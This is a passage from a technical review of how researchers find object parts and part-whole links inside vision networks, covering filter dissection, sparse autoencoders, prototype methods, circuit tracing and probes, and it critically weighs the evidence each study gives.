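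The network's training task also affected the results. The best combinations averaged 24.2 after training to detect objects, 23.2 after training only to classify them, and 18.1 after training to classify scenes. The average was 26.1 in VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network also trained to detect objects.

PASCAL-Part doesn't label every part, so the first test could miss filters that respond to unlabelled ones. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore had two expert annotators look at the ten strongest responses of each of the 256 filters for each kind of object. A filter passed if at least seven of the ten showed the same thing. On average, only 18 filters (7%) responded to a part of the given kind of object. The annotators found 29 parts that the dataset lacked, including the bicycle's frame, hub, spokes and tyre. They also judged that filters detected 59 of the dataset's labelled parts,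 compared with 34 by AP. The difference comes largely from judging a filter on its ten best images. Earlier researchers had done the same informally, which may explain why they reported so many part detectors.

Some filters that looked like part detectors responded to different parts in different kinds of objects. One responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. It might have been responding to whatever touches the ground, or to something people have no word for.

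### Parts the network uses

A filter can respond to wheels without affecting the network's answer. To measure each filter's effect, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set its output map to zero and recorded how far the score for the correct object class fell. They called a filter discriminative if its average fall was more than twice the standard deviation across all filters. Only about 9 of the 256 filters met this standard for a given object class.

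| What the filter responds to | All filters | Discriminative filters |
|---|---|---|
| A part people can name | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else, such as a colour, half a part or several parts together | 10% | 30% |
| Nothing the annotators could identify | 78% | 18% |

Filters for named parts are therefore much more common among the discriminative filters than among the rest. Zeroing the 9 or so discriminative filters lowered the average score, initially 69.2, by 48.6, while zeroing all the others lowered it by 28.8. Unlike a probe, this experiment changes the network itself, so it gives direct evidence about what the network relies on.

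The same figures also limit the claim. For each kind of object, 18 filters respond to a named part, but only four of them are among the nine discriminative filters. The other 14 or so make little difference by themselves.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then reversed the experiment by blacking out parts in the images. The wheel was the only part that mattered much for recognising bicycles. Doors and wheels mattered for cars, but windows mattered most for buses, whose wheels are often hidden in this dataset. Across all 105 parts, the damage to recognition from removing a part correlated at 0.65 with how well filters detected it. They take this as evidence that networks learn the parts that help them recognise objects.

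Part size could explain most of that correlation. Size correlated at 0.87 with the damage and at 0.7 with detection. Holding size fixed, the remaining correlation between damage and detection is

$$\frac{0.65 - 0.87 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.87^2)(1 - 0.7^2)}} \approx 0.12.$$

Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.2. Filters do detect some small parts well, such as bicycle wheels and people's heads, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues cite these as support for their explanation. But over the whole set of parts, their data don't clearly separate the effect of a part's usefulness from the effect of its size.

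### Patterns across many units

Bau's rotation leaves open the possibility that a network stores parts as patterns over many units. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had already started from that hypothesis in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*. They ran a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet over cropped photographs of one kind of vehicle at a time. At sampled positions in a layer's grid, they took the whole vector of activations, one number per filter, and scaled it to length 1. They grouped the vectors with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres so that each vector lies close to one of them, and merged similar groups. The method uses no part labels and ignores where in the image each vector came from.

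They call each resulting group a visual concept. There were 176 for cars and 237 for bicycles. To use a visual concept as a detector, they measured the distance from the vector at each position to the group's centre and counted a detection if it was below a threshold.

On 35 types of car part labelled for the study, the best visual concept for each part reached a mean AP of 0.53, compared with 0.36 for the best single filter. For bicycles, the figures were 0.83 and 0.75. On a separate dataset that marks single points on objects, a visual concept found bicycle wheels with an AP of 0.78, close to the 0.80 of a linear classifier trained on labelled points.

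Both methods benefited from having the best match for each part picked after the fact. A set of only 64 visual concepts still scored higher on car keypoints than the best of the 512 filters, 0.40 to 0.38, so the advantage of visual concepts did not come from having more of them.

Visual concepts and named parts don't match one to one. Some concepts responded to two, three or four parts that look alike, such as a car's side window and front window. Several concepts could also cover different areas of the same part, and other concepts responded to sky or railway tracks. Both concepts and filters scored better when Wang and colleagues tested each part from its best viewpoint. A visual concept is closer to a group of similar-looking patches than to a component with a function, so a wheel seen from the side and the same wheel seen from the front may end up in different groups.

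*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) instead used labels to combine units. For each concept, it learned one weight per filter so that a weighted sum of the filters' thresholded maps reproduced the region that people had labelled. The weights form a vector that describes how the layer encodes the concept. A filter that responds to both wheels and clock faces could receive a positive weight for "wheel", while one that responds only to clock faces receives a negative weight, which cancels the first filter's response to clock faces. Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts needed several filters and that one filter often helped encode several concepts. As with a probe, a good fit doesn't show that later layers use the information.

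Given this later work, AlexNet probably has information about more than 34 of the 105 parts. That figure counts only the parts that individual filters, or unions of their detections, could pick out. A union can only add detections, whereas a weighted sum can also use one filter to rule out another's errors. However, no one has rerun the 105-part test with all these methods on the same network.

### Clustering the patches of self-supervised transformers

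Visual concepts came from networks trained on object labels. A vision transformer can also learn from photographs without labels, which is called self-supervised training. DINO, for example, trains a network to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Earlier evidence gave little reason to expect parts from self-supervised training. Among the AlexNets that Bau and colleagues tested, the self-supervised ones had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors.

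Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2022) found that DINO's patch features group by part. They pooled the patch features from a set of images and ran k-means on them. Next, they used the network's attention to choose the groups that belonged to the main objects and discarded the background. Running k-means again on the remaining patches divided the objects into parts.

Because the images share one set of groups, the parts match automatically. If the patches on a cat's ears and a dog's ears have similar features, they fall into the same group and receive the same number. Clustering each image separately would also produce an ear region in each, but it would not show which region of the cat matched which region of the dog.

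The user still chooses how many groups to make. With few groups, a whole head may be one part, and with more, it may split into ears, eyes and muzzle. Clustering also assigns each patch to exactly one group, even if several descriptions apply. A patch on a red wheel could be grouped with other wheels or with other red things, but not both.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) remove that restriction by allowing several features at the same patch. Let $h_i$ be the activation vector for patch $i$, with $d$ numbers. An SAE has a dictionary $D$ of $c$ directions, where $c$ is much larger than $d$, and a small encoder network $f_\theta$ that computes a list of $c$ strengths, $z_i = f_\theta(h_i)$. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise

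$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\lVert h_i - z_i D\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z_i\rVert_1\Big).$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation from the dictionary. The second is the sum of the absolute strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. A common variant, TopK, instead keeps only the $k$ largest strengths. A patch on a red wheel might be 2.1 times a "wheel" direction plus 0.8 times a "red" direction. Researchers can work out these meanings only after training, from the images that activate each feature.

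In practice, a feature that seems to mean "wheel" is often active on only some patches of a wheel, while different features are active on the others. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this problem to the formula above, which adds up a separate cost for each patch and has no term that involves two patches at once. Shuffling an image's activation vectors would leave the total unchanged. The formula therefore doesn't reward explaining a whole wheel with one feature rather than with different features on different patches.

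The SAE treats the features at neighbouring patches as statistically independent. Mencattini and colleagues show that they are dependent in DINOv2, a later self-supervised transformer. A patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than an equal number of random patches from the same image did.

Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits the strengths into two parts, $z_i = s_i + r_i$. The smooth part $s_i$ is for content that a patch shares with its neighbours, and the sparse local part $r_i$ is for edges and small details. Besides penalising the size of each part, training adds the cost

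$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\big(\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert_2^2 - \lVert r_i - r_j\rVert_2^2\big) + \kappa \sum_i \lVert r_i\rVert_2^2\Big],$$

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of each pair. The cost rises when neighbours differ in their smooth parts and falls when they differ in their local parts. The final term keeps it from falling without limit.

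Suppose four patches lie in a row along a tyre and all weights equal 1. If one feature has strength 1 at all four patches, the smooth cost is zero because neighbouring patches agree. If two features alternate along the row, each with strength 1 where it is active, each of the three neighbouring pairs contributes $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, so the cost is $\tfrac{\mu}{2} \times 6 = 3\mu$. The sparsity penalty in an ordinary SAE is the same in both cases, because the strengths add up to 4.

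One encoder estimates the smooth part of a patch using only the neighbouring patches. A second encoder then encodes the remainder.

Mencattini and colleagues compared SAEs with the same dictionary size and sparsity on DINOv2 features. For each labelled class in ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, they found the feature that detected it best and expressed its score as a percentage of a linear probe's score. With TopK, the remedy raised this percentage from 57.5 to 65.4. It also raised, from 15.5 to 25.9, a measure of whether patches in the same labelled region have more similar features than equally distant patches in different regions. Ratings of how clear and consistent the features looked also improved, though these came from a language model rather than people.

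The improvement came with less accurate reconstruction, especially of fine detail. This loss matters more for parts than for the classes in the test, which include grass, ceilings and paintings, because a pedal or a spoke may occupy one patch or less, and smoothing can lose detail that small. Two adjoining parts, such as a tyre and the rim inside it, might also merge into one smooth region. The results show that coding patches independently harms features for larger regions, but not whether the remedy helps with small parts.

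### One concept per location

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) returns to assigning each place in the image to one group, but records appearance separately. It uses a frozen DINOv2 and learns without class labels, part labels or text. It describes each image with at most 16 prototypes, which are learned reference vectors from a dictionary of 1,024 shared across all images.

The system combines patch features from the last four layers of DINOv2 and enlarges the grid from 16 by 16 to 32 by 32 positions. It compares the feature vector $z_u$ at each position $u$ with every prototype $w_n$, which Pardyl and colleagues call a concept, using the squared distance $\lVert z_u - w_n\rVert_2^2$. Each concept's score at a position depends on how well it fits there relative to the other concepts. The system keeps the 16 concepts with the highest average score over the image, then labels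 each position with the number of the one that fits it best, producing a concept map.

A concept number alone can't distinguish a spoked wheel from a solid disc. The system therefore averages the features over each concept's region, scales the average and the concept's prototype to length 1, and subtracts the prototype. The result captures how a particular wheel differs from the prototype wheel. The system then divides this difference into 16 groups of numbers and replaces each group with one of 64 stored options. Pardyl and colleagues call the resulting discrete code an attribute.

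Finally, a small transformer, the decoder, learns to reproduce DINOv2's summary vector for the whole image from only the concept map and the attributes. A linear classifier on the reproduced vector reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% on DINOv2's own vector.

The concept map alone does not achieve this, since removing the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. A reader can see from the map where the wheel and frame are, but much of the information the classifier uses is in the attributes, which are far harder to interpret. Each concept's attribute has 16 groups with 64 options each, so it can take $64^{16}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$, different values.

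Pardyl and colleagues used PartImageNet, a collection of images with outlined parts, to test whether a concept picks out the same part in different images. They described each outlined region by how much of it each concept covered, then ranked the regions of all other images by similarity to it. The top-ranked region was the same kind of part 79.7% of the time, compared with 43.9% for a control that used only which part labels tend to occur together.

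The margin over other methods was small on this measure. ProtoQuant, another prototype method, reached 79.2% using only its label-free training stage. A first hit also requires just one similar region in the collection. On mean average precision, which rewards ranking all the matching regions near the top, DisParQ scored 30.5 out of 100 and the best label-free alternative scored 27.0. Searching with a concept usually returns one good match, but many other examples of the same part rank low. PDiscoFormer, which discovers parts using class labels, scored 45.9 on a somewhat different set of queries.

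People also found the concepts fairly easy to recognise. In a study by Pardyl and colleagues, 120 participants saw examples of a concept and chose which of four regions in a new image matched it. They were correct 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for the prototype network PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, a dictionary built on features aligned with language, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants also rated DisParQ's concepts as the most consistent. However, the task tests only whether people can match a concept to a region.

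### Preserved accuracy and the backbone's own computation

The 83.2% shows that DisParQ's description retains enough information to predict DINOv2's output. It doesn't show that DINOv2 itself recognises objects through these concepts, because DisParQ assigns them only after DINOv2 has finished running, and the decoder that reads them is a new network trained to imitate DINOv2's output. Similarly, a moderately compressed image file retains enough information for a network to recognise most photographs, but this doesn't show that the network works with the file format's square blocks.

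Pardyl and colleagues also remove concepts one at a time and measure how far the predicted class's score falls. In the examples they examined, the four largest contributions made up 56% to 100% of the total positive drop. This shows what the new decoder and classifier depend on. To learn what DINOv2 depends on, a researcher would have to change the corresponding activity inside DINOv2 and run its remaining layers, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did when they set AlexNet's filters to zero. A concept may also describe more than its own region, because DINOv2's patch features carry information from elsewhere in the image.

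The map also has only one level. In a parse tree, a position on a spoke belongs to the spoke, the wheel and the bicycle at once. DisParQ gives each position a single concept number, so the regions of two concepts can be adjacent but never nested. If the dictionary has separate concepts for spokes and wheels, a position labeled "spoke" can't also be labeled "wheel". An SAE can have "spoke", "wheel" and "bicycle" active at the same patch, which is one reason researchers look for hierarchies among SAE features, but the SAE doesn't record which is part of which.

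## Finding the links from parts to wholes

A network can have one feature that is active on wheels and another that is active on bicycles without using the first to compute the second. The bicycle feature might depend on the frame alone, or on a texture common in bicycle photographs. The network links wheels to bicycles only if its bicycle feature depends on its wheel feature.

Researchers have offered statistical association, connection weights and interventions as evidence of links from parts to wholes. Two features are associated if they tend to be active in the same images, perhaps at a steady distance from each other, but this can happen simply because the things they detect appear together in photographs. Weights are stronger evidence, because a large positive weight from a wheel feature to a bicycle feature means that the wheel feature can increase the bicycle feature's activation.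 In an intervention, the researcher tests whether this connection matters by silencing the wheel feature and measuring how much the bicycle feature's activation falls.

A successful intervention doesn't show that one thing is part of another. If a network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, silencing its "road" feature will lower its "car" feature, just as silencing a "wheel" feature would. The researcher needs some other reason to call the wheel a part of the car and the road context.

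### A car detector and its weights

The best-known part-whole link comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the network neuron by neuron in *Zoom In* and found a neuron that detects cars in a layer somewhat past the middle. It uses earlier features for windows, car bodies and wheels.

In a convolutional network, the connection from one feature to another is a small grid of weights, with one weight for each position of the earlier feature relative to the later one. The car neuron's weights for windows are positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom, and its weights for wheels are negative at the top and positive at the bottom. Suppose each part adds 2 in its proper place and subtracts 1 in the wrong one. Windows above wheels contribute 4, while wheels above windows contribute −2. If the weights were the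 same at every position, both arrangements would contribute the same amount.

These weights supply a node for the whole, links to its parts and a rough spatial relation. Because they are fixed before any test image is shown, they can't be a coincidence of which photographs a researcher chose. But Olah and colleagues' reading of the weights is approximate, because they multiply two successive convolutions together and treat them as one, ignoring a nonlinear step in between. They propose testing a circuit, their name for a set of features and the weights that connect them, by editing its weights and checking the result, but they report no such experiment on the car neuron. For simpler neurons that detect curves, they set all the weights by hand according to their understanding of the circuit, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

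A second circuit resembles an Or node. Over several layers, InceptionV1 keeps separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to either. In units that detect a head together with a neck, the head excites the unit only if it is on the correct side. This somewhat surprised Olah and colleagues, since the network could have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

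The layer after the car neuron shows why a whole tree is hard to read this way. That layer has no dedicated car neuron. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, which Olah and colleagues call superposition. They suggest that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Someone following the strongest weights upwards from "wheel" would reach "car" and then a set of dog detectors. When two connected neurons have five meanings each, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible links.

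### Graphs mined from feature maps

Tracing circuits by hand is laborious. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, automated the search for links, using the positions of activations instead of the weights. Their method assumes that one filter may respond to several parts, such as a horse's head and its neck, so it splits each filter into part patterns. These patterns become the nodes of a graph with one level for each chosen layer. In VGG-16, they used four layers and split each filter into 40 patterns in the lower two and 20 in the upper two.

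The method learns the graph from the top down. It first finds patterns in the highest layer, then looks in the layer below for activation peaks that keep a steady distance from them across images. Each node $V$ has a usual position $\mu_V$ and links to a set $E_V$ of $M$ nodes in the layer above. If the method has located a linked node $V'$ at $p_{V'}$ in the current image, it expects $V$ at $p_{V'} + \mu_V - \mu_{V'}$. The fit of a peak at position $p$ combines all these expectations:

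$$P(p \mid V) \propto \prod_{V' \in E_V} \mathcal{N}\big(p \,\big|\, p_{V'} + \mu_V - \mu_{V'},\ \sigma_{V'}^2\big)^{1/M},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell-shaped curve centred on the expected position. Suppose a front-wheel pattern usually lies 30 pixels to the right of a frame pattern and 60 to the right of a rear-wheel pattern. In a new photograph the frame is at 100 and the rear wheel at 74, so the two predictions are 130 and 134. If both are equally reliable, a peak at 132 fits best. The procedure alternates between locating the patterns in the training images and revising the usual positions and links, for 20 rounds. A dummy node absorbs activations that no pattern explains.

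Zhang and colleagues tested whether nodes stay on one part by measuring how much each node's distance from a bird's head, back and tail varied between images. In VGG-16, the variation was 0.064 of the image diagonal for graph nodes and 0.140 for raw filters. Graph nodes also varied less in two residual networks and in the encoder of an image generator. The comparison favours the graph, however, because the method chooses nodes for their steady positions, which is also what the test measures.

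A more independent test measured how accurately the nodes could locate named parts with very few labelled examples. On bird photographs, the average error was 0.086 in normalised distance, compared with 0.233 for the best of the other methods. For six animal categories in another dataset, it was 0.177 compared with 0.244. Zhang and colleagues used an And-Or graph for this step but defined its alternatives for each part by hand.

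These results concern the nodes. The links have a different problem, which is that they need not connect a part to its whole. In the bicycle example, the rear wheel appears above the front wheel in the graph because it helped to locate the front wheel, although neither wheel is part of the other. A link records only that one pattern lies at a predictable distance from another in the next layer up. Zhang and colleagues suggest that low-layer patterns can be regarded as components of high-layer ones, but their procedure doesn't require the upper pattern to cover the lower one. Each lower node also has 15 nodes above it, since $M$ is 15 in their experiments. The graph is a useful map of which patterns tend to appear where, but it isn't a part tree, and it rests on association alone.

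### And-Or graphs from masked images

Ren, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, built And-Or graphs from interventions on the input. They divide an image into regions, hide different combinations of them, and record the network's output each time. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. The interaction of those regions is the output that no smaller combination accounts for:

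$$I(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} I(T).$$

Suppose a network's bicycle score is 0 when everything is hidden, 1 with only the front wheel visible, 2 with only the frame, and 7 with both. The interaction of wheel and frame is $7 - 1 - 2 = 4$, the amount by which their joint effect on the score exceeds the sum of their separate effects. If adding the lawn raises the score by 0.5 whatever else is visible, its interaction with the other regions is zero.

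By definition, the interactions sum to the network's output for every possible masking. Experiments show that a small number of them account for most of the output. The method turns each of these into an And node over its regions. When several share a combination, such as wheel and frame, the method can give that combination its own node, producing a layered graph.

This is better evidence of joint use than steady distances are. But the intermediate nodes are there to shorten the description, and the network might not compute anything that corresponds to them. The researcher chooses the regions in advance, so the graph can't reveal that half a wheel was the relevant unit. Twelve regions already give $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ maskings. A photograph with most of its regions blanked out is also unlike anything in ordinary training data. A large interaction between car and road would produce the same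 kind of And node as one between wheel and frame.

### Circuits in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, attention lets every patch influence every other, so a complete circuit for one image would involve links between hundreds of tokens at every layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a way to simplify this. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. The method trains an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and treats the SAE features as nodes. It then averages each feature over all the tokens and estimates how strongly a feature $u$ in one layer affects a feature $d$ in the next, and through it the class score $m$:

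$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u - u'),$$

where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. If the class score rises by 0.5 for each unit of $d$, $d$ rises by 0.4 for each unit of $u$, and $u$ is 3 units above its median, the link has an importance of $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 3 = 0.6$. Starting from the features that matter most in the last layer, the method works backwards and keeps the few features in each earlier layer with the strongest links to those already chosen.

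The formula approximates the effect of an intervention, and real interventions on 1,500 ImageNet images largely supported the circuits. One test measured how much of the class score a circuit preserves by itself, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Another measured how much the activation of a circuit's features in later layers fell, on average, when its features in one layer were silenced.

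| Transformer | Class score preserved | Same, random features | Fall in later features | Same, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 94.1% | 30.2% | 54.5% | 35.6% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 27.5% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| CLIP (trained to match images with captions) | 82.3% | 27.0% | 53.8% | 31.1% |

The second test matters more for links, because a set of features could preserve the class score without influencing one another. The fall of about 54% is well above the fall of about a third for random features, but that baseline is high enough that much of the effect isn't specific to the chosen links.

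In the circuit for one photograph of a freight car, a "freight car" feature near the end of the network draws on three features in the previous layer: a container, a wheel and graffiti. Only the container and the wheel are plausibly parts of the car. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and the network has learned to rely on it. The method doesn't distinguish the graffiti link from the other two.

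One experiment covered seven classes with known misleading cues, including graffiti for freight cars. It removed the feature for each cue and measured how well the network separated images of the real object from images containing only the cue. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. No matching experiment removed the wheel feature, so the best-tested link in the freight car circuit is the one from graffiti, which is not a part of a freight car.

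A circuit for a Granny Smith apple mixes relations even more. Green features dominate the first six layers, followed by round shapes, then round fruits, and finally a feature specific to Granny Smiths. Colour and shape are attributes of the apple, and "round fruit" is a broader category that includes it. A circuit for an upper-half curve runs from lines to short curves to a larger curve, much as in InceptionV1, and its earlier features do describe pieces of the later one. The human label on each feature determines which of these interpretations applies. The links don't include positions, because the method has averaged over the tokens, so they can't show whether the wheel was under the container or on a lorry in the background.

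### Patches that belong to the same object

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, kept the individual patches and asked the narrower question of whether a probe can detect that two of them belong to the same object. An ordinary linear probe takes one token at a time, but theirs compares two, $x$ and $y$, using a score of the form $(Wx) \cdot (Wy)$, where $W$ is a learned projection. Self-attention compares queries and keys in a similar way, so the network could make this comparison itself. The probe was right more than 90% of the time. Removing the information it used made the network's features less useful for later tasks, which suggests that the network uses this information too.

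When two bicycles overlap, this kind of information could show which wheel goes with which frame. But swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves the score unchanged, so the score can't show that one patch belongs to a part and the other to the whole containing it. Two patches on the front wheel and one on the saddle are grouped only as three patches of one bicycle. A researcher could train the same probe separately on "same wheel" and "same bicycle" labels. If both versions worked, the nested groups would be closer to a tree, but its levels would come from the labels.

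### Hierarchies among sparse autoencoder features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compares six types of SAE, most of them designed to encourage a hierarchy. It studies links between general and specific concepts, not part-of links. Its findings are still relevant to parts, because researchers could easily mistake a hierarchy of SAE features for a part tree.

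For the main comparison, Grandien and colleagues trained every SAE on CLIP's summary vectors for whole images, with about 6,140 features in the dictionary and 64 active per image. Only H-SAE comes with its own links. For the other types, they ran each SAE on 500,000 images and linked a parent to a child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's total activation. They then removed very small groups, features with too many children, and links that merely skipped a level.

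| SAE | How it encourages a hierarchy | Features in the graph | Links | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | It doesn't; it keeps the 64 strongest features | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | Separate groups of features with different sparsity penalties | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| ArchMSAE | Reconstruction from nested dictionaries, from 96 features up to all | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
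| ActMSAE | Reconstruction with nested numbers of active features, from 64 up to all | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | Features chosen one by one, each to explain what the last ones left over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 361 upper features, each with 16 lower features of its own | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |

So most of the hierarchies have two levels. MP-SAE gives no graph, because it selects features one at a time, which makes similar features less likely to be active together. Only ActMSAE goes much deeper, and some of that depth may be repetition, since for around 1,700 of its features, the closest sibling was active on mostly the same images. Its features become clearly more specific from the first level to the second, but hardly any more specific below that.

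Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements and defined a score for each that needs no human labels. The last column of this table shows how the scores apply to a link the team did not test, with "car" as the parent and "wheel" as the child.

| Requirement | What the score measures | "Wheel" under "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How alike the images are that activate a feature | Could pass |
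| Hierarchical abstractness | How often the child's images are more alike than the parent's | Probably fails, since wheels also appear on bicycles and lorries |
| Sibling similarity | How alike the typical images of a parent's children are | Passes too easily, since doors and wheels appear in the same photographs |
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is | Fails whenever the wheel belongs to something else |
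| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active | Fails for a close-up of a wheel |
| Frequent refinement | How often at least one child is active when the parent is | Passes if any part is visible |
| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child | Could go either way |

The plain TopK SAE has no built-in hierarchy, but it did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so a researcher can still arrange its features sensibly by meaning. It did poorly on how parents and children behave together. EWG-SAE was no better and often slightly worse. ArchMSAE mostly learned general features with no clear order between parent and child. ActMSAE had the best combination, with general parents often active alongside specific children. H-SAE's design forces parents and children to be active together,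 and they reliably were, but many of the children had no recognisable meaning. The results were broadly the same for SAEs trained on DINOv2 and on Gemma-4, a language model that accepts images.

Absorption also affected every method. An SAE can activate only a limited number of features for each image. If the "corgi" direction already includes what corgis share with other dogs, activating "dog" as well uses one of those features and adds little, so "dog" may stay off. Researchers already knew about this hard form of absorption. Grandien and colleagues also identified a soft form, in which both features are active but the parent weakens as the child gets stronger. Suppose an image contains 3 units of general dog content. If "corgi" supplies 1 unit, "dog" has to supply the other 2, but if "corgi" is twice as strong, "dog" has to supply only 1. The correlation between parents and their strongest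 children was positive on average for every SAE, but it was negative in many groups within each one. Grandien and colleagues think that fixing this may require less sparse SAEs.

The shallow hierarchies are very weak evidence about parts, because the rule for building the graph excludes most part-of links before scoring. Even if an SAE had perfect features for every part of a car, the graph could contain none of the car's part-of links. In the earlier example of 100 photographs, "car" was active in 44% of the images with wheels, far below the required 90%. Making "wheel" the parent instead gives 75%, which is still too low. "Road", however, was visible in exactly 90% of the car photographs, so it would just qualify as a parent of "car".

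When parts do appear, they are mixed in with kinds. One ActMSAE hierarchy puts chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. It also puts angels under birds, probably because of the wings. Another hierarchy groups swimming pools with billiards under "pool", a connection that comes from CLIP's training on captions. The SAEs for CLIP and DINOv2 also could not record location, because they received one vector per image. Soft absorption could well affect parts too, since it comes from sparsity, not the meaning of the link. If a feature for car wheels already carries much of the information that the "car" feature would supply, "car" might activate more weakly on the patches where a part tree needs both features to be active. To find out, researchers would have to train SAEs on patches and build the graph with a rule suited to parts.

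### Data with a known tree

Nobody knows what tree a network trained on photographs ought to contain. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by generating data from its own grammar, the random hierarchy model. The grammar starts with one of $n_c$ class labels. Each label can expand into any of $m$ groups of $s$ high-level features, each of those features into any of $m$ groups of $s$ lower-level features, and so on for $L$ levels. The network receives only the bottom row of $s^L$ symbols and has to predict the class. In And-Or terms, the choice among the $m$ groups is an Or node and each group is an And node. No two features share a group, so every input has exactly one correct tree.

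For deep convolutional networks, the number of training examples needed was roughly

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L.$$

With 8 classes, 4 alternatives, groups of 2, and 3 levels, this gives $8 \times 4^3 = 512$. The grammar can generate far more inputs than that, $8 \times 4^7 = 131{,}072$, because each one involves $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ choices among 4 alternatives. The number of examples that shallow networks need grows exponentially with the length of the input. Cagnetta and colleagues explain $P^*$ as the point at which the correlations between small groups of symbols and the class become large enough to distinguish from chance. Alternatives with the same meaning have the same correlations, which lets the network learn that they are interchangeable.

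The researchers replaced a group of symbols with another that has the same parent and measured how much each layer's activity changed. Once the training set reached about $P^*$, the activity became largely insensitive to these swaps. Early layers became insensitive to swaps near the bottom of the tree, but only deeper layers became insensitive to swaps higher up. This would be like replacing a bicycle's spoked wheel with a solid disc and finding that the activity of a wheel node stays the same.

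This is good evidence that a network can recover levels of a tree when trained only on class labels, but the data are unusually favourable. Every part has the same number of subparts, nothing moves or overlaps, and the convolutional filters can match the group size exactly. If the network is insensitive to swapping one group for another, it treats the two as the same thing, but it may not store a link from that thing to its parent.

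Chinese characters come with a known part-whole hierarchy. A character consists of components, which are made of strokes and sometimes contain smaller components. *Learning Part-whole Hierarchies from the Sequence of Handwriting* (Li, Schlangen and Klakow, 2023) represents each of 6,840 characters as a string of stroke types with brackets around the components. For example, 仁 has two components of two strokes each and becomes [[32][11]]. The models received a series of images in which the character appeared stroke by stroke, with the current stroke in red, and had to output the string. A small convolutional network, trained to recognise the five stroke types, supplied the image features.

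| Model | Whole string correct | Strokes correct, ignoring brackets | Smallest components correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 29.4% | 34.4% | 57.9% |
| LSTM | 41.1% | 44.7% | 62.3% |
| Transformer | 64.9% | 72.7% | 83.7% |

The GRU and the LSTM are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. From the errors on the smallest components, Li and colleagues conclude that none of the models composes characters robustly. The first two columns show that much of the error is in the strokes. When the transformer got every stroke right, it also placed every bracket correctly in $64.9 / 72.7$, or 89%, of cases, and the recurrent networks did so in 86% and 92%, though the characters with correct strokes may be the simpler ones. But having to produce brackets made the recurrent networks much worse at the strokes. Without that requirement, the GRU got 76.8% of the stroke strings right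 and the LSTM 84.4%, while the transformer stayed at about 72%.

Self-supervised features also worked better after further training on stroke labels. On a measure of overlap with the correct string, where 100 is perfect, models scored between 31 and 52 without this training and between 64 and 77 with it. Li and colleagues take this to mean that conceptual guidance is important for learning part-whole hierarchies. But the labels named only the strokes, and the strings consist of strokes, so part of the gain may come from better recognition of individual strokes.

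Li and colleagues trained the models on bracketed strings, so the study tests whether a network can learn to write down a tree. It can't show that a network trained for another purpose represents one internally. The strokes also arrive already separated and mostly one component at a time, which gives the network help that a photograph wouldn't.

### Layer order and part order

Several of these methods treat features in later layers as wholes and features in earlier layers as their parts. Networks do tend to compute simple features first, but these aren't parts of later features in the way that wheels are parts of a bicycle.

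Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, fitted probes to every layer of a vision transformer trained on image labels. Some probes predicted whether a patch contained a human-marked boundary, and others predicted how far away its contents were. The linear boundary probe did best at layer 5, with an average precision of 0.833. For depth, Sanghavi reports a lowest error of 0.0875, or about 88 centimetres, at layer 8. Probes on an untrained network did clearly worse at both tasks, so training had produced most of this information. Sanghavi concludes that the network builds a spatial hierarchy, with local structure first and the layout of the scene two or three layers later.

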